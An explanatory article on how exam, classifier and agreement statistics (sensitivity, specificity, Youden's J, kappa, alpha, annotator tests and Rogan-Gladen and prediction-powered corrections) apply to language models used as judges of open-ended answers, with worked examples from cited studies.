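# What exam and classifier theory can say about language models that judge open-ended answers

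## In what sense does a judge of open-ended answers sit a multiple-choice exam?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades work such as essays, computer programs, summaries or medical advice. A person may have written the work, but more often another language model did. Developers use judges because open-ended work has no single right wording. A simple program can check whether a pupil ticked the right box but not whether an essay is good, and human markers are slow and expensive. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), a program scores the multiple-choice items of Japan's national school assessment and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the written answers. For *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), researchers typed out law students' handwritten exam answers, which human examiners had already marked, and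 had an LLM judge mark them again.

In these cases the judge can be seen as a candidate in a multiple-choice exam as well as an examiner, because it usually chooses one of a few labels, and anyone who knew the right label could mark each choice right or wrong. A good deal of older theory about exams, medical tests and classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) can then be applied to the judge, provided the theory's assumptions hold.

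### From an essay to a label

Suppose a candidate in a philosophy exam writes 500 words on whether past experience can justify the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. The candidate explains David Hume's point that any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, then concludes, without much support, that science is irrational.

A program pastes the question, the essay and some instructions into one prompt and sends it to the judge. The instructions list the criteria and the possible verdicts, which are the labels or scores that the judge can give an item. The judge writes a paragraph or two of reasoning and ends with its verdict in a fixed format. The reasoning might say that the essay explains the circularity well but that its last step doesn't follow. A second program searches the text for the fixed format, keeps the verdict and discards the reasoning.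 For the baseline judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), this program takes the last A or B in double square brackets.

The label a judge gives depends on which labels its instructions allow. The simplest options are "correct" and "incorrect". Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, counts such two-valued verdicts among the most common in practice, and possibly the most common. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a prompt of this kind, which begins "You are a teacher grading a quiz" and gives the judge a right and a wrong answer for comparison. The Hume essay would probably be marked "correct", since its main point is right.

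In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The Hume essay loses to an essay that explains the circularity equally well and stops there.

A checklist breaks the judgment into yes/no questions and adds a rule for combining them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), judges graded reports on the security of simulated cloud systems, and a report passed only if every check came back "yes". One correct report described a storage container that exposed payroll files to anyone. It failed because the judge answered "no" to three of eight checks, all for things the task had never required, such as a recommendation to switch off anonymous access. Requiring a "yes" on every check also compounds the errors of individual checks. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good reports, and they err independently,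 only about 60% of good reports pass (0.95 to the tenth power). When Asgari and colleagues relaxed the rule for one rubric to allow one "no", the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

Scores from 1 to 10 or 0 to 100 also fit the comparison with a multiple-choice exam, because in practice judges use a short scale rather than a continuous one. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 responses from 0 to 100. Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five, and used a few of them so often that the scale was equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels. This applies when the judge outputs its single most probable score. Averaging over the probabilities it assigns to each score would give something close to continuous. Researchers also convert scores into simpler labels. *Benchmarking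 LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) turns scores and rankings into pairwise preferences before counting how often a judge is right.

The same essay can be judged "correct", "worse", "fail" and "7" without any of the four verdicts being a mistake, because the instructions determine which question the judge is answering. In exam terms, whoever writes the rubric sets the questions. Asgari and colleagues kept the judge and the graded outputs fixed and changed only the content of the rubric, which moved the pass rate of correct outputs from 2% to 100%.

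### MT-Bench, and graders as classifiers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the pairwise format its standard shape. Existing benchmarks mostly used questions with short, checkable answers, and they were poor at distinguishing the chat assistants that users liked from the raw models those assistants were built on. MT-Bench instead has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

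Six models answered the questions. LLM judges, including GPT-4, compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. The LLM judge's prompt asks for a short explanation and then one of three labels: A, B, or C for a tie. LLM judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, so Zheng and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders, recorded a win only when the same answer won twice, and counted anything else as a tie. They also tried having LLM judges rate single answers from 1 to 10 and grade answers using a reference solution.

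They had already tried LLM judging in a blog post, as had several other groups. They then made it systematic and compared it with human votes, which GPT-4 matched about as often as people matched one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the pairwise prompt with the same three labels.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, emphasizes that a judge comparing two answers returns only "a", "b" or "tie", however long or unusual the answers are. In this sense "Graders are often classifiers," even when the work they grade is not classification. A theory that needs a finite list of possible answers doesn't help us evaluate an essay writer, but it can be applied to the essay's judge, and perhaps to whoever judges that judge.

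The claim that a judge often sits a multiple-choice exam describes its task and implies little about the model itself. The documentation of NTQR, a Python package for evaluating test-takers without an answer key, warns that a model that takes a two-option test is not therefore merely a two-option classifier. It compares the step from prose to label with a teacher turning a philosophy essay into a number, and calls this "digitization". This step discards the judge's reasoning, so a judge that prefers the right essay for a bad reason still earns full marks. The claim doesn't cover every judge, since one whose product is written feedback for the author isn't classifying anything.

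### Reading a confusion matrix

Marking the judge requires an answer key, meaning the list of right verdicts, whether or not anyone knows it. Suppose human examiners supply one for 100 essays and the judge then grades the same essays:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Truly incorrect | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

A table like this is a confusion matrix. Its first row gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly correct essays that the judge marks correct, which is 54/60, or 0.90. The second row gives its specificity, the share of truly incorrect essays that the judge marks incorrect, which is 28/40, or 0.70. The prevalence of correct essays is 60/100 and doesn't depend on the judge. If a single model wrote all the essays, prevalence is that model's true accuracy. Someone who saw only the verdicts would estimate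 it as 66%, the share of all essays that the judge marks correct.

Youden's J combines the two rates into one number, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here is 0.60. It equals the judge's chance of passing a good essay (0.90) minus its chance of passing a bad one (0.30). A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, the same as for a coin toss. The lowest possible J is −1, for a judge that is always wrong, and reversing that judge's verdicts would make them all correct.

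Accuracy, the 82 verdicts out of 100 that match the key, is not enough on its own because it weights the two rates by how many essays of each kind are in the set. One rubric that Asgari and colleagues tested passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones, which makes J about 0.04. Its accuracy would be 89% on a set where 90% of reports are flawed, but 52% on an evenly split set.

The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms. The second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. (The judges here are detecting rule-breaking instead of correct answers, which doesn't affect J.) Collot and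 colleagues argue for using J to choose judges that will compare models. Someone who has to investigate every false alarm might still reasonably pick the second judge.

With three labels the table grows a row and a column. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, took 25 MT-Bench comparisons, used the weighted majority of human expert votes as the key, and tabulated how other graders did against it. One grader was a panel of MT-Bench's own authors:

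| Key | Panel: a | Panel: b | Panel: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| tie | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The right answers lie on the diagonal, 14 out of 25. Three rates replace sensitivity and specificity: the panel was right on 1 of 4 "a" pairs, 9 of 14 "b" pairs and 4 of 7 ties. Twenty-five pairs are far too few to rate the panel, but the table would have the same form if the grader were a language model.

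### When "b" means something

In a classification task, a label means the same thing on every item, but in a multiple-choice exam its meaning can change from one question to the next. If "a" stands for "dog" in a set of photographs, the number of a's in the key is the number of dogs. In a geology exam, "b" may be basalt on question 4 and the Jurassic on question 5, so the number of right answers labelled "b" depends on how someone arranged the options, not on geology.

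The counting is identical all the same. Write Q(a) for the number of items whose true label is "a", R(b) for the number of times the judge answered "b", and R(b,b) for the number of those answers that were right. With two labels, every "b" answer that was wrong must have landed on a true "a". The true a's therefore divide into those the judge got right and those it wrongly called "b":

Q(a) = R(a,a) + R(b) − R(b,b)

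Corrada-Emmanuel works through a ten-item test on which the judge answered "a" four times and "b" six times. Suppose the key contains seven a's and only one of the judge's b's was right. The correct answer to the other five items it marked "b" was "a", so the judge got exactly two a's right. A report that it got three a's right would be false, whatever the test was about. The share of right answers is also calculated without reference to what the items mean. It is (R(a,a) + R(b,b)) divided by the number of items, where R(a,a) and R(b,b) are the numbers of a's and b's the judge got right. This equals the sum of the accuracies on each label, weighted by that label's prevalence.

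Swapping the letters of the options in a multiple-choice exam can change a candidate's accuracy on each letter without changing their total score. Suppose a four-question exam has the key a, b, b, a, and a candidate answers a, b, a, a. They get three questions right, including both a's and one of the two b's. If we swap the two options on the last question, the key becomes a, b, b, b and the candidate's answers become a, b, a, b. They still have three right, but the prevalence of "a" has dropped from 1/2 to 1/4, and accuracy on "b" has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although the candidate's knowledge hasn't changed. Sensitivity, specificity and J therefore describe a judge only when its labels keep their meaning from item to item, as "correct" and "incorrect" do.

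Pairwise verdicts are a mixed case because "a" and "b" change meaning from pair to pair, while "tie" always means the same thing. On the first of the 25 MT-Bench pairs, "a" is GPT-4's answer, and on the second it is the answer of LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. The key has 14 b's and 4 a's, which mostly reflects which model was in which slot. For two-option tests, the NTQR documentation advises assigning the options to letters at random, so that on a long test the two letters appear about equally often in the key. However, an LLM judge that leans towards the first slot treats the letter as meaningful even if the examiner does not, and this alone will make its accuracy on "a" differ from its accuracy on "b".

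### Four assumptions

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) addresses a version of this problem in anthropology, which is how to learn from questionnaires what members of a culture know when the researcher doesn't know the right answers. Its model assumes that the same answer key applies to all informants, that their answers are independent given that key, and that each informant is equally competent on every question. Theories of LLM judges make closely related assumptions, plus one about labels.

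The first assumption is a finite set of labels. Binary, pairwise and checklist verdicts satisfy it by design, and scores come close.

An answer key also has to exist. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assume that people can tell a correct response from an incorrect one, and that they either agree or have a protocol for settling disputes. This is a much stronger assumption for travel blog posts than for arithmetic. Corrada-Emmanuel concedes that checking verdicts for logical consistency cannot show whether the test had right answers.

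A judge's sensitivity and specificity also have to be the same on new items as on the items used to measure them. This may not hold, since on biology questions Fiedler estimated the same judge's J at 0.09 when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's.

Finally, the judges' errors have to be independent, meaning that among items with the same true label, one judge's mistakes must not predict another's. Suppose three judges each wrongly pass 30% of bad essays. If their errors are independent, a majority vote wrongly passes about 22%. If all three wrongly pass the same essays because they overrate long-winded writing, the majority vote still wrongly passes 30%, the same as a single judge.

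Few results need all four.

| Kind of result | Finite labels | Key exists | Stable error rates | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out impossible grades for judges by counting their verdicts | needed | needed | – | – |
| Correcting a model's judged accuracy with error rates measured elsewhere | needed | needed | needed | – |
| Estimating judges' accuracies from their votes alone, in the classic models | needed | needed | needed | needed |

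Counting results don't need to assume that judges err independently. They keep every possibility that fits the verdicts, including those in which the judges err together, so they narrow down a judge's grade without determining it. A correction can involve a single judge, in which case shared errors don't arise, but it requires a calibration set of items with both a human label and the judge's verdict. The classic vote-based models need no human labels, but they depend most on independence because they infer competence only from agreement, and two judges that make the same mistakes also agree.

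## What does agreement with humans show about a judge?

The usual evidence that an LLM judge works is that its verdicts match people's. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same label. Suppose human examiners pass 90 of 100 answers. A judge that passes everything agrees with them on 90. A selective judge that passes 85 of the 90 good answers and fails 5 of the 10 bad ones also agrees with them on 90. The two judges have the same percent agreement, but only the selective one has any ability to tell good answers from bad.

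Cohen's kappa separates the two by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance if both raters kept handing out labels at their usual rates but ignored the answers. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A judge that passes everything would agree 90% of the time with examiners who passed 90% of answers at random, so its chance agreement, p_e, is 0.90 and its kappa is 0. The selective judge passes 90 of the 100 answers, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and its kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

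Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement we would expect between two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels. Alpha can handle any number of raters and missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

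| | Judge that passes everything | Selective judge |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.44 |
| Share of answers passed | 100% | 90% |

The selective judge's kappa equals its J only because the judge happens to pass as many answers as the examiners do. If the same judge graded 1,000 answers, 990 of them good, with the same error rates, it would pass 935 of the good answers and 5 of the 10 bad ones. Percent agreement would rise to 94% and kappa would fall to 0.13, while J would still be 0.44. A kappa therefore describes a judge on one set of answers, and comparing kappas from sets with different shares of good answers can mislead.

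### High agreement, wrong scores

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem on a deliberately easy task. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short reference answers, and thirteen judges marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect". Eleven of the judges were language models and two were programs that look for the reference answer in the text. People rarely disagree about such answers; three human markers matched their majority vote 98.5% of the time.

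Nearly all the judges had high percent agreement with the human marks. To correct for chance, Thakur and colleagues used Scott's pi, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels. They had used kappa in an earlier version but dropped it because of documented theoretical problems. Llama-3 8B, a small open model, agreed with humans well over 80% of the time, but its pi was only 0.59. Three larger models had a pi in the high 0.80s, but the scores they gave the nine models still differed from the human scores by up to 5 points.

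Some judges with more than 90% agreement gave scores that differed from the human scores by more than 10 points. For any one model, this gap can't exceed the share of answers on which the judge and the humans disagree, so the 90% is presumably an average over the nine models, with lower agreement on the models that had large gaps. The size of the gap also depends on whether the judge's errors cancel. The selective judge above rates 90% of answers as good, the same share as the examiners, although it is wrong about ten answers.

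These judges are several generations old, so their particular scores are weak evidence about current judges. But many of the older judges sometimes rejected an answer that matched the reference word for word, and disagreement about the question can't explain that.

### What MT-Bench's experts agreed on

MT-Bench includes tasks such as travel blog posts and roleplay, so it may not have an answer key that almost everyone accepts, as TriviaQA does. Zheng and colleagues reported that their human experts agreed with each other on 81% of comparisons between answers to the opening questions. That figure leaves out ties, which removes about a third of the votes. With ties counted, the experts agreed 63% of the time. Random voting would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Agreement between GPT-4 and the experts rose from about 70% when the competing models were closely matched to nearly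 100% when one was much stronger.

Overall, GPT-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with each other. It agreed with them 85% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 81% between experts, and 66% of the time when ties were included. We would expect this if the experts' disagreement is noise and GPT-4 is less noisy. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, each expert finds it with the same probability h, and everyone errs independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability h² + (1 − h)², which is 81% if h is about 0.89. GPT-4 would then agree with an expert 85% of the time if it were right on about 94% of comparisons, which would make it a better judge than the experts. If it shares some of their mistakes, 94% is too high. If the comparisons have no single right answer, neither 89% nor 94% measures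 accuracy.

One further result from the same study suggests that both things happen. When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the expert its verdict and explanation. The experts called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. So in at least 41% of cases an expert found a different verdict reasonable and kept their own anyway. A choice that someone takes back may have been a slip, but that explanation doesn't fit a person who stands by one verdict and accepts another. (Some experts may just have been polite, or impressed by a fluent explanation.)

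### Forcing one label on an ambiguous item

A rater may find more than one label reasonable for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. For example, whether a message is toxic can depend on the cultural setting. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater has to pick one label. The alternative is to collect a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable.

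Forced choice loses information. Let f be the chance that a rater who finds both labels reasonable picks "toxic". Ignoring careless errors:

P(picks "toxic") = P(finds only "toxic" reasonable) + f × P(finds both reasonable)

Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many patterns of response sets, the sets of labels each rater would accept, fit the same forced choices. Suppose 40% of raters pick "toxic" when they must choose one label. It may be that 40% accept only "toxic" and 60% accept only "not toxic". Or 80% may accept both labels, with half of them picking "toxic", while the other 20% accept only "not toxic". The share of raters who would accept "toxic" is 40% in the first case and 80% in the second, and collecting more forced choices would not show which case is true.

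This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Imagine 100 messages, of which people find 40 clearly toxic, 30 clearly harmless and 30 open to either reading. When forced to choose, people call the ambiguous ones "not toxic". Judge X sorts the messages into the same three groups as people do, but calls the ambiguous ones "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge Y misses 10 of the clearly toxic messages and rates all the ambiguous ones clearly harmless. Judge Y has the higher forced-choice agreement, 90% to 70%. Suppose the developer wants a filter that blocks anything people could reasonably call toxic, and lets each judge give response sets. Judge X then makes the right decision on all 100 messages and Judge Y on 60.

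Real judges differ in how they resolve ambiguity. For the task of rating the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one measure of forced-choice agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the error in that estimate by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

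The human data in this experiment are partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this assumption over the range they had measured in the judges. The experiment shows that forced choice can badly mislead a developer, but how often it does so in practice depends on human response sets, which nobody had collected for these tasks.

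The preferred remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option, with a rule for when raters must use it. For existing forced-choice data, collecting both kinds of rating on about 100 items recovered most of the lost performance in the experiments. Response sets may take raters more effort.

### Could the judge replace one of the annotators?

None of these statistics comes with a pass mark. A judge whose kappa with the majority label is 0.6 might be poor, or it might be as good as any human annotator, since individual annotators don't always match the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most of their cases, 50 to 100 items:

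1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the excluded annotator.
3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the excluded annotator's, and how often the reverse is true. A draw counts for both.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the fact that the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
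5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three annotators labelled an item *a*, *a* and *b*, and the judge labelled it *a*. If we exclude the third annotator, the judge matches both remaining labels and the excluded annotator matches neither, so the judge wins. If we exclude the first, the judge and that annotator each match one of the two remaining labels, so both get credit.

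The allowance of 0.2 is generous. If the judge is at least as good as an expert on 75% of items and the expert is at least as good as the judge on 90%, the gap of 0.15 is within the allowance, so the judge "wins" given enough items. A judge that passes is an acceptable substitute at its price, but it may still be worse than the annotator.

Calderon and colleagues ran six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with at least one prompting method, but success varied with the question. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on colour features but did poorly on the lesion's shape. No model passed on MT-Bench. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time and on average did at least as well as the excluded expert on 77% of items, yet it didn't significantly beat any of the three experts. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding that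 GPT-4 matches experts about as well as they match each other. Calderon and colleagues' MT-Bench data had 120 items with about two experts per item, so excluding one often left only one for comparison, and the test has little power when annotators often disagree.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet. The test repeatedly draws items and a few human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the judge passes if the disagreement, 1 minus alpha, grows by significantly less than a tenth. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 95, slightly under half.

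### Comparing judges and people on contested items

A judge's agreement with people is an average over easy and disputed items. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) group items by how closely the human raters agreed and compare the judge with a human within each group. They use three software datasets, which contain 1,163 summaries of code with three ratings each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change) with six ratings each, and 124 snippets of Java code that nine students rated for readability.

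Earlier studies compared a judge's agreement with the median human score to the raters' agreement with one another. This favours the judge, because the median averages away some of the individual raters' quirks. He and colleagues instead hold out each human in turn and measure that person's agreement with the median of the others. On readability, Mistral Large's alpha of 0.28 beats the 0.23 among the students, but a held-out student reaches 0.40. The table gives the results over all items for the judge that the original studies had found best:

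| Task and criterion | Judge | Judge's alpha | Held-out human's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, content (Java) | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Code summaries, content (Python) | GPT-4-turbo | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The humans lead everywhere, though only slightly on why a change was made, and the readability gap could be chance.

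The judge seems to agree with human raters better than another human does on some contested items, but the way these items were selected lowers the humans' agreement. The three raters gave three different scores for content to 23 of the Java summaries and 68 of the Python ones. On these, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while a held-out human's was about 0. These summaries were grouped together because the raters disagreed about them. If three people score a summary 1, 3 and 5, none of them can agree closely with the other two. The judge's score played no part in the selection, so it can still fall near the middle.

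He and colleagues checked this by treating one human rater as the judge and using only the other two to decide which summaries were contested. The human judge also beat the baseline, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. So the apparent superhuman performance on contested summaries mostly reflects how the researchers selected them.

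Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached 0.45 to 0.54 on what a commit changed, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4, but only 0.60 to 0.64 on why it changed, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. The newer models ran on prompts from the original studies, which may have suited the older models better. Alpha can also exaggerate a failure for the same reason as kappa. Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03 on the 85 messages where all six people gave the same score for "why", partly because those scores were so unevenly distributed that a few deviations could bring alpha down to zero.

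### Noise around a truth, or a fact about the item

Researchers can treat these disagreements in two ways. The first is as noise, which assumes that every item has a right label and that raters miss it through carelessness, lack of skill or unclear instructions. More raters and better instructions would then bring the majority closer to the right labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with discrete labels, the best possible judge on their test always predicts the majority vote, which makes sense if the majority is our best estimate of the truth. A summary score proposed by He and colleagues gives items less weight the more people disagree about them, which makes sense if contested items carry little information about the truth. When commit messages are rated on what the commit changed, the most contested 45% of messages get 8% of the weight.

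If disagreement among people is a property of the item, a 60/40 split may be the most accurate description of it. A judge that labels the item "toxic" isn't wrong just because 60% of people labeled it "not toxic". Giving contested items almost no weight discounts the cases where the choice of judge matters most.

Counting votes can't settle which view is right for a given item, because a two-to-one split can come from careless raters who agree in principle or from careful raters who don't. Asking the same people again would help, since their slips should change from one occasion to the next while their considered judgments should mostly stay the same. Disagreements caused by unclear instructions are harder to classify, because they can be stable even though a better rubric would remove them. How to treat disagreement also depends on the purpose. Omar and colleagues point out that training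 or evaluating a model usually requires one target per item, so only the signal that annotators share matters, while in other research the disagreement is itself the subject. They recommend their test only where alpha among humans is at least 0.2, because below that there may be little shared signal to preserve.

Even if disagreement is a fact about the item, much of classifier theory still applies if someone defines the key differently. One option is to use a population and a threshold: a message counts as toxic if at least half of the users in some country would call it toxic. Sensitivity, specificity and J then have their usual meanings, but they depend on the threshold. Suppose that nearly everyone would call 20 of 100 messages toxic, 40% of people would call another 20 toxic, and almost nobody would call the remaining 60 toxic. A judge flags the first 40. With a threshold of 50%, its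 specificity is 60/80 and its J is 0.75. With a threshold of 30%, its J is 1. Only the threshold has changed, and choosing it is a policy decision.

Another option is to make "both labels are reasonable" its own label, which adds a row and a column to the confusion matrix. An evaluator can also keep a separate key for each group of people, so that a judge has one sensitivity for, say, younger users and another for older ones. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test within each group, because a judge can pass on the whole pool while failing to match a smaller group.

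The theory has to be applied more carefully when each item is forced to have a single label. If people split 60/40 on every item, the best possible judge agrees with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time, so 60% agreement doesn't mean 40% error. And two judges that both adopt a defensible minority reading will seem to have made the same mistake when they are marked against the majority's answers.

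## How do a judge's errors distort a score, and can the score be corrected?

If people have settled on an answer key and a judge's error rates are fixed, its errors distort a model's score in a predictable way. Write θ for the model's true accuracy, q1 for the judge's sensitivity and q0 for its specificity. A response can pass in two ways. Either it is correct and the judge recognises this, which happens with probability q1·θ, or it is incorrect and the judge misses the mistake, which happens with probability (1 − q0)(1 − θ). The expected pass rate is the sum:

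p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (1 − q0) + J·θ

The second form is a straight line. It starts at the rate at which the judge passes bad answers and rises by J points for every point of true accuracy. The judge in the first section's confusion matrix had q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, so J is 0.6 and every model it grades can expect a score between 30% and 90%:

| True accuracy | Expected pass rate | Error in points |
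|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 80% | 78% | −2 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

When a model's true accuracy rises 30 points, from 50% to 80%, its score rises by only 18. Lee and colleagues work through the same case and show that the score is too high when true accuracy is below (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is 0.75 here, and too low when it is above. At 75%, the judge wrongly passes 7.5 answers in every 100 and wrongly fails the same number, so the errors cancel. Calling a judge "lenient" therefore means little unless we also know the model's true accuracy.

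If the error rates are the same for every model and J is positive, the models keep their ranking, but the gaps between their scores shrink. If the error rates differ between models, each model has its own line, and the ranking can change too.

### Rogan and Gladen's correction

Epidemiologists met this problem in disease screening. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are sick. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction, which solves the equation above for θ:

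θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂0 − 1) / (q̂0 + q̂1 − 1)

The hats mark estimates. The pass rate p̂ comes from the test set, and the two error rates come from a calibration set. If the example judge passes 78% of answers, the corrected score is (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60, or 80%.

With more than two labels, the judge's confusion matrix replaces the two rates, and its inverse converts the observed shares of verdicts into estimated shares of true labels. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that gives each of 1,000 conference papers one of six scores and avoids the extremes. It gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265. But estimating a six-by-six matrix requires enough calibration items for each true label.

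The formula can also return a negative accuracy, which is impossible. This happens when the observed pass rate is below the estimated rate at which the judge passes bad answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in a check of whether titles recommended by language models were in a shop's or site's catalogue. For the MovieLens catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three human-labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

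### How many human labels the correction takes

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score. With n test items, and a calibration set of m1 correct and m0 incorrect responses:

Var(θ̂) = [ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)²·q̂0(1 − q̂0)/m0 + θ̂²·q̂1(1 − q̂1)/m1 ] / J²

The first term is the uncertainty in the pass rate. It almost disappears if the judge grades enough responses, and running the judge is cheap. The other two terms come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly, and only more human labels reduce them. The J² appears because the correction divides by J, which multiplies any error in the numerator of the estimate by 1/J and the variance of that error by 1/J². The variance is multiplied by about 2.8 when J is 0.6 and by 25 when J is 0.2.

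Lee and colleagues say that about 200 calibration labels give a 95% interval less than 0.1 wide when the example judge has passed 30% of a very large test set. This case is unusually favourable because the judge passes 30% of bad answers, so a pass rate of 30% implies a true accuracy of zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the formula gives an interval about 0.18 wide with 200 labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect responses. Narrowing it to 0.1 takes about 640 labels.

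Someone with 640 human labels could instead ignore the judge and report the share of responses that people marked correct. This takes only about 380 labels for an interval of the same width. With this judge, the corrected score is less precise than the share from the same number of human labels, whatever the model's true accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected score can be more precise only when both exceed about 0.85. When both are 0.9, it is more precise for models with true accuracies between about 17% and 83%.

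None of seven judges met this threshold on a set of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where the preferred answer was easier to identify.

The extra noise can also make a ranking less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena 100 times, each time using a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never put all six models in the right order, while the corrected scores did so 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right 86% of the time and the corrected scores only 46%. GPT-4.1's errors had hardly changed the order, so the correction mostly added noise. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the corrected scores were right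 75% of the time and the raw scores 61%.

### Correcting the average instead of the error rates

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled items and shifts the judge's score on the other items by that amount:

θ̂ = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − verdict) on the labelled items

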